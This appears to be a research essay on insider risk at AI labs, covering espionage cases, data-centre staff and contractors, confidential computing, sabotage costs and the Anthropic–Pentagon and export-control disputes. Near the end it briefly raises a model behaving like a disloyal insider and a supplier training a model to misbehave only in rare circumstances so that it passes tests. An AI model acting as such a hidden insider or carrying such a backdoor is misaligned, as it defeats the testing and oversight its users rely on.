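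Direct employment may also have mattered. Tesla employed its worker directly, while many of the agents worked for a contractor in another country and may have felt little loyalty to Coinbase. But direct employment does not guarantee loyalty, since Google employed Ding directly and paid him well.

The criminals could also keep asking, which may matter more than either of these. If one worker in a hundred would accept a bribe (an invented figure), a criminal who asks one person will fail 99% of the time, but asking 300 people gives a 95% chance that at least one will accept. The criminals could use any of Coinbase's many support agents, so its workforce could have been just as honest as Tesla's and still have included enough bribable people to cause the breach.

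Asking 300 people is dangerous for the criminal, though, because about 297 of them will refuse. If one in ten of those reported the offer, the company would receive about 30 warnings. The Tesla worker's refusal alone would have stopped that one attempt, but Kriuchkov might then have asked someone else. Because the worker also reported the offer, Kriuchkov was arrested.

### Engineers and everyone else

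| Case | Who | Access | Taken or attempted | Motive | How it came to light | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | An engineer | The building, but no authority to enter the room | Recordings of executives' meetings | Unknown; prosecutors point to a Saudi job offer | Staff found the recorder | Accused; pleaded not guilty; released on bond in November 2026 |
| Google, 2022–23 | A software engineer | Documents he needed for his work | More than 2,000 pages of trade secrets | A better career | A tip, then a search of old records | Convicted of theft; sentenced in September 2026; appealing |
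| TSMC, 2025 | Two engineers and a former colleague at a supplier | Confidential files, and friends who could open them | Details of a chipmaking process | Helping the supplier win orders | Routine monitoring | Charged in August 2025 |
| Super Micro, 2024–25 | A co-founder, another employee and a contractor | Sales and shipping | Export of restricted servers to China | More sales | A federal investigation | Accused; charged in March 2026 |
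| Coinbase, 2025 | Support agents, many working for a contractor | Customer records | Details of about 69,000 customers | Bribes | Monitoring, then a ransom demand | One former agent arrested in December 2025 |
| Tesla, 2020 | A factory worker, who refused | The company's network | Malicious software and a ransom | $1 million offered | The worker reported it | Briber pleaded guilty in 2021 |

The people accused or convicted in three of the six cases are engineers. Contractors' staff took part in the Coinbase case, and one of the three people accused in the Super Micro case is a contractor. No guard, cleaner or data-centre technician is accused in any of the six cases. The factory worker, who comes closest to being a physical operator, protected the company.

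Part of this imbalance probably reflects a real difference in risk. Engineers can open valuable documents, know which ones matter and can offer to put the contents to use, so other companies have a reason to recruit them. Rongshu wanted Ding to run its technology. No start-up would make that offer to Google's night guard, even if the guard had photographed many documents. A guard who wanted to sell a secret would have to find a buyer and persuade them that it was genuine.

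Hoffman and colleagues found that guards committed 41% of the insider crimes at guarded targets such as banks and museums, where the loot was mostly cash or objects, which are easy to recognise and sell. Guards may therefore appear less often in corporate espionage cases because corporate secrets are less useful to them, not because they are more honest.

The imbalance may also come from how companies and governments detect cases and choose which to pursue. Google logged its engineers' file transfers, so it could reconstruct what Ding had done a year and a half earlier, but a company has no comparable record of what a cleaner saw on a desk. The authorities also give AI secrets a high priority. The FBI arrested Alfozan within about nine days of the recorder's discovery. In *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, Goswami (2026) took the speed and publicity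 as a sign of how much the US government thinks is at stake. A guard who stole a laptop from the same building would probably face an ordinary theft charge, and few people outside the company would hear about it.

Companies can also deal with contractors' misconduct quietly. Coinbase caught some of the support agents looking at records without a good reason and dismissed them months before it made the affair public, which it did only after the criminals demanded a ransom. If the criminals had only defrauded individual customers, the case might still be unknown.

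An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose engineers at AI companies committed ten thefts, and guards, cleaners and technicians also committed ten. If 30% of the engineers' thefts became public but only 5% of the other group's did, we would expect to know of three thefts by engineers, and there would be about a 60% chance of knowing of none by the others. A record of three known thefts by engineers and none by the others would then be unsurprising, even though the two groups had stolen equally often. If 30% of both groups' thefts became public, the chance of knowing of none by guards, cleaners and technicians would be only about 3%, and the same record would be strong evidence that engineers were the greater risk. Nobody knows the real percentages, and we can't estimate them from six cases picked because they made the news.

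The thieves who get caught may also be unusually careless. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on a "marketing spree" for the technology. Ding might have escaped notice for longer if he had not appeared on stage in Beijing.

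According to the FBI's complaint, Kriuchkov tried to reassure the Tesla worker with a story about an insider who had helped his group more than three years earlier and still worked for the company it had attacked. He had an obvious reason to invent this, but if it was true, that insider would be missing from every list of known cases.

On balance, engineers probably are the greater risk for secrets kept in technical documents, because they have both access and buyers. The cases say much less about the other operators, and an AI company shouldn't take the lack of prosecutions as evidence that its guards and contractors are safe. They also leave out the most valuable target, since nobody in the six cases is accused of taking model weights. (What physical access to the servers would allow is a separate matter.)

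### Secrets that people can overhear or remember

In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell its staff about an internal Google library, then asked whether the library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, "but knowledge is not", once a person had left the job. This oversimplifies American law, which can protect a trade secret even after somebody memorises it. But employees may take their general skills to a new employer, and courts often struggle to separate those skills from the old employer's secrets.

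Ding's distinction is more convincing as a description of security. Google could find the files he had copied, match them to its own and show them to a jury. If he had instead read the documents and remembered the main ideas, there would have been no upload to find. He would probably have remembered only a small fraction of 2,000 pages, but an algorithmic secret can be short enough to tell a rival in one sentence, such as which of five training methods works and that the other four waste months of computing time.

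People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's meeting contains about 9,000 words, or some 54,000 bytes of text. A two-terabyte set of model weights is about 37 million times as large. A limit on outgoing data can catch a file of that size, but a limit low enough to stop a few pages of notes would also stop ordinary email.

More people also need to know the secrets. Most staff can use a model without having its weights, so a lab can keep the weights on a few machines and let almost nobody copy them, but researchers have to know a training method to use it. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year (another invented number), the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with ten people and 78% with 300. Some of those people will also legally move to rival labs and take what they know with them.

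Guards, cleaners and caterers can also learn secrets they were never meant to know. Staff talk about their work in corridors, lifts and canteens, and leave it on whiteboards overnight. Support workers pass through the same rooms, often when the researchers have gone home. Most of them would not know which remarks were valuable, which is some protection, but a person can hide a recorder without understanding the conversations it picks up. Staff used the room at OpenAI to discuss unpublished research and technical progress, so a working recorder there could have captured secrets that its owner had no authority to hear.

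Listening is also much harder to detect than copying. In the model of an operator's choice, the chance of getting caught, *q*, would be close to zero for someone who overheard a secret and repeated it to a friend, so even a large penalty would deter little. The lab might see a rival using its method a few months later, but the rival could have discovered it independently, since labs working on the same problems often make the same discoveries.

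Algorithmic secrets are at least harder to use than weights, because someone with only a method still needs engineers, data and computing power to train a model. Ding had thousands of pages and years of experience with Google's systems, and he still struggled to persuade investors. A Chinese venture capital firm turned down his project with Rongshu in 2023 because many technical points were missing. Another company said Google's systems were so specialised that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. A cleaner who overheard one good idea would have far less to sell, unless the buyer was a rival lab that already had the engineers, data and computing power to use it.

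## What could data-centre staff and contractors steal or disrupt?

The secrets in the corporate espionage cases mostly came from office computers and meeting rooms. A data centre holds other things worth stealing, including model weights and expensive chips, and it depends on power and cooling systems that somebody could break. A worker's access depends on when they are on site, because the people and equipment change over the site's life.

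| Stage | Who is there | What they could steal | What they could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Thousands of builders from many firms | Building plans, copper, tools | Walls, wiring and pipes, sometimes with effects that appear years later |
| Installation | Hauliers, suppliers' engineers, technicians | New chips and servers | Hardware and its built-in software, before the lab starts using it |
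| Operation | A few hundred technicians, guards and cleaners | Weights and chips | Power, cooling and the training of the model |
| Repair | Outside specialists, some working remotely | Faulty parts and the data on them | The system they came to fix |
| Disposal | Hauliers and recyclers | Old disks and chips | Very little |

### From construction to disposal

A half-built data centre has no model weights and few chips, so an ordinary thief would find mostly building materials, though these can be valuable. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, reports that the authorities recovered about $300,000 of copper wire and $1 million of data-centre equipment from a trailer at a truck stop near Chicago.

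Building plans may matter more in the long run, because builders still know where the cables are after a company cancels their badges. Wilkinson took the site plans while working as a labourer at Koeberg, and the ANC later used him to attack the plant. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a tour of a data centre with former special forces soldiers, who wanted to know which company had built it and who made the fire alarms.

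Builders also affect how well a site protects secrets. Thiergart and colleagues want the rooms that hold weights to have an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding to keep the equipment's radio signals from leaking out. If a builder leaves a gap, through malice or carelessness, the lab may not find it once the walls are finished.

The chips arrive during installation, along with baseboard management controllers, which monitor each server's temperature and power and keep running even when the server is off. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's chips for these controllers. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who compromised the controllers and their management software could spread the damage across a whole cluster of machines. Someone who tampered with hardware during installation might therefore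 threaten model weights that arrive months later.

Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling is a good way to check that a security feature works, but it would probably miss a few doctored chips. In a hypothetical delivery of 100,000 chips, ten of which had been altered, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including any of the altered ones.

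Weights reach the site when it starts operating. During training, the lab regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the unfinished model, so that training can restart after a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that checkpoints are portable, so the site may hold many copies worth stealing before the lab has a product to sell. Far fewer people work there by then, but no federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with access to American AI data centres, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

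Outsiders return to make repairs, often at short notice. When a broken pump is costing the company money every hour, a manager is strongly tempted to let the engineer in and do the paperwork later. The same temptation led the Russian nuclear institute to turn off its radiation detector on Thursdays. Contractors may also take faulty disks and servers off site.

Disposal is probably the easiest stage to protect, because nobody is in a hurry and the weights may be out of date. If the lab encrypted a disk and then destroyed the key, a recycler who kept the disk couldn't read it. Without encryption, the lab has to trust that the recycler shredded the disk.

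### Microsoft's digital escorts

Engineers can make some repairs without visiting the data centre. Microsoft provides cloud computing to the US Defense Department, which requires anyone handling its sensitive data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. Many of the engineers who knew how to fix Microsoft's software lived abroad, including in China. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had worked around the requirement for nearly a decade.

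When the Pentagon's system needed maintenance, an engineer in China who had no security clearance would take on the job and meet online with an American "digital escort" who had one. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the system.

Many escorts couldn't tell what the commands would do. Insight Global, a staffing contractor, advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour, less than the unarmed guard's post in Atlanta paid. It required a clearance but listed technical skills only as preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges with engineers in China each month. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them told ProPublica.

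Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped to develop the scheme, said safeguards such as system activity logs left minimal risk. Matthew Erickson, an engineer who had worked on the scheme, said the escort provided "a recording and a witness". He accepted that an escort could miss a harmful command, but thought the foreign engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

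A recording is useful mainly after someone becomes suspicious. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for more than a year before a tip led it to look at them. ProPublica did not trace any attack to the digital escorts, but their lack of skill makes it hard to know whether one happened.

The arrangement lasted partly because of the cost of the alternative, which was to hire Americans to maintain the system directly. Pentagon officials had raised that possibility, but Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that it would have made the move to cloud computing prohibitively expensive. A project manager who helped recruit the first escorts worried that the low pay wouldn't attract people able to spot a problem.

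Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work that July, after the arrangement became public. ProPublica reported that in August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an outside audit and his department began investigating whether the engineers had compromised national security. New Pentagon rules in September banned staff based in China and required escorts to be "technically qualified" in the systems they supervise. According to ProPublica, companies must also log each command, along with the identities and countries of the escort and the engineer.

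In December 2025, President Trump signed a law that bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the Pentagon's cloud systems. It also requires the defence secretary to brief Congress by June 2026 and then annually for three years. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 how its investigation and audit were going.

These changes cover the Pentagon but not an AI lab's private contracts. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had also used similar escorts in a cloud service for other parts of the government.

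The government had vetted the escorts, and as far as anyone knows they wanted to protect its data, but they knew less than the people they were watching. A data centre has the same problem when a guard accompanies a cooling engineer. The guard can see whether the engineer puts a disk in a bag, but probably can't tell whether the engineer has set a pump to fail next month.

The engineers' location also matters. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security services. Erickson saw no reason to suspect colleagues more because of their country. He may well have been right about their characters, but a government could still pressure them even if they were honest.

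### Encrypting the model while it runs

A lab that can't vet everyone near its machines can try to protect its data with encryption, which scrambles the data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and someone who controls the machine may be able to read it then. *Confidential computing*, also called encryption in use, tries to prevent this.

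The chip contains a secret key that only it can use. Before sending the weights, the lab's software checks a record, signed with that key, that identifies the chip and the software running on it. This check is called *attestation*. If the record is correct, the lab sends the encrypted weights. The chip decrypts them inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, and encrypts any data before it leaves.

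This can protect a lab from many of the people it depends on. A technician who removes a disk gets only scrambled data. An administrator at the cloud company, who could normally inspect any machine the company owns, can't read the weights either. That would be valuable to Anthropic because some of its suppliers compete with it. But the supplier can still see how much power the machines use and how much data goes in and out.

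Confidential computing gives less protection against people with physical access to the machine. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from the threats they are meant to withstand. The manufacturer promises that hostile software can't read the protected area, but not that someone who opens the case can't. Later research has shown that physical access can defeat some of these protections.

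The protection has other gaps. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it relies on a separate processor in the same machine, so the lab has to trust that processor too. A research design called Ascend-CC removes this dependence. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that someone could leak data by combining several operations that the lab had authorised individually. IAPS adds that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Independent researchers struggle to check this because the designs are secret.

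Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to resist tampering and control their own protection, and they want shielded racks around the machines that handle model weights. Chipmakers need years to design such chips, and a lab can't add the features to chips it has already bought. Until such chips are available, a lab has to combine encryption with limits on who can touch the hardware.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes this combination much further. It proposes special sites for running finished models, with one-way data links, software that rarely changes and very few people allowed inside. An ordinary commercial site couldn't work under these restrictions. RAND thinks builders could make the special sites now with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they would be so inconvenient.

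Even perfect encryption would not keep a machine running. A technician who can't read a single weight can still turn off the server.

### Stealing a model or stopping it

Unlike a saboteur, a thief has to get the model's weights out of the building, so their size helps the lab defend them. A two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy out over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. If the lab limited the connection to one megabit per second, the transfer would take about 185 days, which would give the lab a good chance of noticing.

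Thiergart and colleagues recommend a physical limit of this kind around the machines that hold weights, so that it still works if other protections fail. The lab's own staff would then have to carry encrypted disks to move a model between sites, and training one model across several distant sites might become impractical. A network limit also wouldn't stop a person at the racks from carrying the weights out, because a two-terabyte disk fits in a pocket.

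Size offers no protection against disruption. A saboteur doesn't need a buyer or any knowledge of AI. Some of the people who could stop a data centre never enter it. The American Security Project reports that a large site can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from a small public utility or rural cooperative with few IT staff. An attack on the utility, or on the electricity supply, could stop the machines from miles away.

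A lab can respond to an outage because it is obvious, but interference with a training run may be much harder to notice, and stopping the run to investigate wastes expensive computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks this cost will complicate decisions about how to contain an attack. A manager who isn't sure whether anything is wrong has a strong incentive to keep the run going.

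A lab can also recover from disruption more easily than from theft. It can't take back a stolen model, but after an outage it can repair the building or, if another data centre has room, move its work there. The American Security Project notes that demand for AI computing currently exceeds supply, so spare capacity is scarce.

Keeping copies of the weights at several sites protects against the loss of one of them, but gives thieves more places to try. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance of a theft and a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and that these risks are independent. Going from one site to three cuts the chance of losing every copy from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance of theft from 1% to about 3%. A lab that fears a rival will copy its model may therefore want fewer sites than one that mainly fears a war or a fire.

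### The claim about a $20,000 attack

Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, which is the best-known claim about how cheap disruption could be. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, and had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists.

The figures are two people's estimates, not the results of a test or a real attack. A former special forces operator who joined the tour estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, though Harris and Harris elsewhere put the budget at $20,000 to $30,000. When they asked the site's head of security how long recovery would take, he replied, "A year? Six months at least."

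Harris and Harris removed the method and the component's name before publishing, which was responsible but prevents outsiders from checking the claim. They also have an interest in the claim, because their firm advises on such threats. However, the head of security had little to gain by admitting that his own site could be offline for a year, so his estimate deserves some weight. It is also plausible, because many important parts have waiting lists of several years.

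The cheapest forms of the attack may no longer work. Harris and Harris call the weakness "easily fixed" because an operator told them that simple, inexpensive additions would block those forms. They say their team found other serious weaknesses at the site, but they removed those details too.

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* includes two outside reactions, but neither discusses the $20,000 attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the claims about security at the lab "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic and said Chinese intelligence services badly outmatched American AI companies, but he was talking about the theft of intellectual property. Harris and Harris also told Perrigo about a real attack on a data-centre component that would have caused months of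 downtime if it had succeeded, but they did not identify the site or the attacker.

A war has since provided better evidence that data centres can stay down for a long time. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the American Security Project. About six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). It could not restore its Bahrain facility either, and customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). But these were military strikes on several buildings, so they don't show what one cheap attack would do.

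Harris and Harris describe a strike by people with special forces experience, but the €140 million sabotage at Doel 4 is closer to the case of a disloyal technician. The saboteur was already inside, so opening the valve probably cost almost nothing. An insider may not need the skills or budget that such a strike would require.

Harris and Harris could be wrong by a factor of 50 about the price of an attack and a factor of six about the downtime, and the attack would still cost far less than the damage. Suppose, for simplicity, that a $2 billion site loses its value evenly over five years. Six months out of action then costs about $200 million, or 10,000 times their estimate of the attack's price. If the attack actually cost $1 million and the site recovered in one month, the loss would still be about $33 million. A company can shorten the downtime by keeping spares of the parts that take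 longest to replace.

### Known incidents in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to find a confirmed case from these two years in which someone who worked at a data centre stole chips or deliberately broke equipment there, but thieves have been stealing the equipment. Experts cited in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) put the losses since June 2026 at more than $100 million. One haul was worth $11.4 million, according to *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware*.

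Thieves have taken much of this equipment on the road. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts such losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars and reports that some of the hardware ends up in China. Morales thinks specialised equipment is probably difficult to sell, but American export controls make advanced chips scarce in China, so buyers there may pay well. Thieves need to know which lorry to rob. They could learn this from a dishonest dispatcher or warehouse worker, or from a hacked account, and the report mentions hacking, so these thefts are weak evidence of insider involvement.

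The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have also thrown homemade explosives at data centres' generators and other outdoor equipment. The clearest labour dispute close to the AI companies, the guards' strike of September 2026, involved offices in California rather than data centres. A strike at a data centre could slow repairs or leave doors unguarded, but managers usually know about one in advance and can prepare.

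The lack of known insider cases may be partly due to underreporting. American data centres have no general duty to report intrusions, so the authorities and the public rarely hear about them, according to the American Security Project. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. Companies that rent out computing power have even more reason to keep breaches quiet, since customers might leave if they found out.

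The American Security Project also cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as common as breaches by outsiders. The surveys may count a borrowed badge or a door left open as a breach, which could explain why insider breaches seem so common when few cases are public. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many technicians steal weights or wreck cooling systems.

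A modest number of serious acts could easily stay hidden. Suppose data-centre insiders commit ten a year and 5% become public (both numbers are invented). We would then expect to hear of one case every two years, with a 37% chance of hearing of none over two years. If there were 100 acts a year, that chance would be less than one in 20,000. With that rate of publicity, the apparent lack of public cases in 2025 and 2026 would be good evidence that insider crime at data centres is not widespread, but very weak evidence that it never happens.

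## What happens when a military or government partner wants something else?

A government that wants to use a model in ways its maker dislikes may be doing nothing wrong, whereas a technician who copies a lab's weights for money breaks the law and betrays an employer. The government has lawful aims of its own, and in a democracy it can point out that voters chose it and not the company's board.

The inequality that describes a guard's choice doesn't apply to a government. Prison and other penalties, the *F* in that inequality, are the main deterrent for a guard. A government acting within the law faces none of them, and it sets the penalties that everyone else faces.

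A lab can hire different guards, but it can't easily change its government. The US government now deals with AI companies in at least four roles.

| Role | Example from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customer | Agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years |
| Protector | Arrested the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI; offered to help labs secure their models |
| Regulator | Required an export licence for two of Anthropic's models |
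| Power that can compel | Threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions |

A company that falls out with its customer may therefore find that it has also fallen out with its regulator and its protector.

### Anthropic's two conditions

The best-documented example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the undisputed facts and is the source for most of the history.

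American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work, and signed a $200 million agreement in July 2025. Anthropic let military users do things it forbids for ordinary customers, including some offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these contractual limits.

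In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on using Claude to make decisions about killing and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such decisions, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

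Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. He might instead take Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

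Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to order this.

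The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic for months, called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The price of refusing

If the Pentagon could only have taken its business elsewhere, refusing would have cost Anthropic at most the $200 million contract. But Anthropic estimated that the wider ban, if it stayed in force, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If the loss were $3 billion, even a 10% chance of the ban would add $300 million to the expected cost of refusing, which is more than the whole contract was worth.

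The threat also works through third parties. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. These companies had no quarrel with Anthropic but didn't want to lose the government as a customer.

Anthropic refused anyway, but a smaller company, or one with more government business, might not have survived refusing. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. If a government can do this much damage to one supplier for refusing, others may comply without being threatened.

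### What the Pentagon feared

The Pentagon has the same principal–agent problem with Anthropic that a lab has with its guards and technicians. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

He gave two examples of the company's attitude. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits, but only if officials called the company for permission in real time. He also said that an Anthropic executive later asked one of the military's software suppliers about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

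The first example is a serious objection if Michael's account is accurate, since a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. Even without phone calls, a contract that forbids a lawful use gives the supplier some power over military policy. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" should not have this power, and many people who distrust him would agree.

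The Pentagon's dependence on outside AI is also growing. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report that GenAI.mil has more than 1.3 million users and that AI models now run on classified networks. They warn that a model could behave like a disloyal insider, whatever its maker intended. This is a reason for the Pentagon to test and monitor every supplier's models, not Anthropic's in particular.

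The claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation did not hold up in the lawsuit. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

That risk is harder to dismiss because, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, a supplier might get a model past the tests by training it to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But any other AI supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so its remaining objection was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

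If the Pentagon didn't trust its supplier, it could also simply have found another one, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law instead of ending the relationship under the ordinary rules for government purchases.

### Two courts, two laws

According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the Pentagon had made separate designations under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures later that month. In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic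 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The law at issue in her court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. She took this to mean covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly for months. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

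Her distinction between open disagreement and secret sabotage is useful for thinking about operators in general. The California guards who voted to strike also stated their demands openly, and it would be unfair to treat them as likely thieves for doing so. But open disagreement does not prove that someone is safe, since many of the saboteurs in the Carnegie Mellon study had quarrelled with their employers first. The government therefore has some basis for inferring possible sabotage from a quarrel, but a very weak one, because many people quarrel with an employer and do no harm.

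A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was partly right, because the second designation was still in force.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

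The two rulings can be reconciled. The law in the Washington case defines supply-chain risk more broadly and does not require a bad motive, as 杨 explains in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*. A court can therefore accept that Anthropic meant no harm and still let the Pentagon exclude it.

This makes the Washington ruling the more worrying one for other suppliers. A company can avoid acting like a saboteur more easily than it can avoid having views that a defence secretary might consider risky. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

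On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

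For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. MeriTalk described a similar split in April, when defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing a supplier that accepts its terms, because otherwise it would have to let companies set part of its policy. It has a much weaker case for damaging Anthropic's other business, and its own lawyers did not defend the broadest part of the ban.

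Other parts of the government did not treat Anthropic as dangerous. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's new model. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model. A company that deals with "the government" may be dealing with several bodies whose aims also differ from one another.

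### Eighteen days without two models

The Commerce Department affected Anthropic's work more quickly than the Pentagon did. On 12 June 2026, it sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any country. Anthropic also needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

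The second part relies on an old American rule that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence firms and chipmakers have worked with this rule for decades by keeping records of who may see what. Complying is harder for a company that serves an AI model to the public, because it doesn't normally know its users' nationalities.

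Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access.

A single letter from the department took two of Anthropic's models out of service for 18 days and locked out people the company trusted, without a disloyal employee or a break-in. A saboteur who did the same would have carried out one of the most disruptive attacks in the industry's history. Unlike a saboteur, the department acted openly, under a law that Congress passed, and the company could negotiate with it. A lab planning for interruptions should still count a regulator's order among them.

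The effect on staff could be serious if it happened again. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad as of July 2023, according to research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Just Security. Some of them will be American citizens by now, and the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, so the share who would lose access is smaller. But a lab might have to stop some projects if it suddenly lost even a fifth of its researchers.

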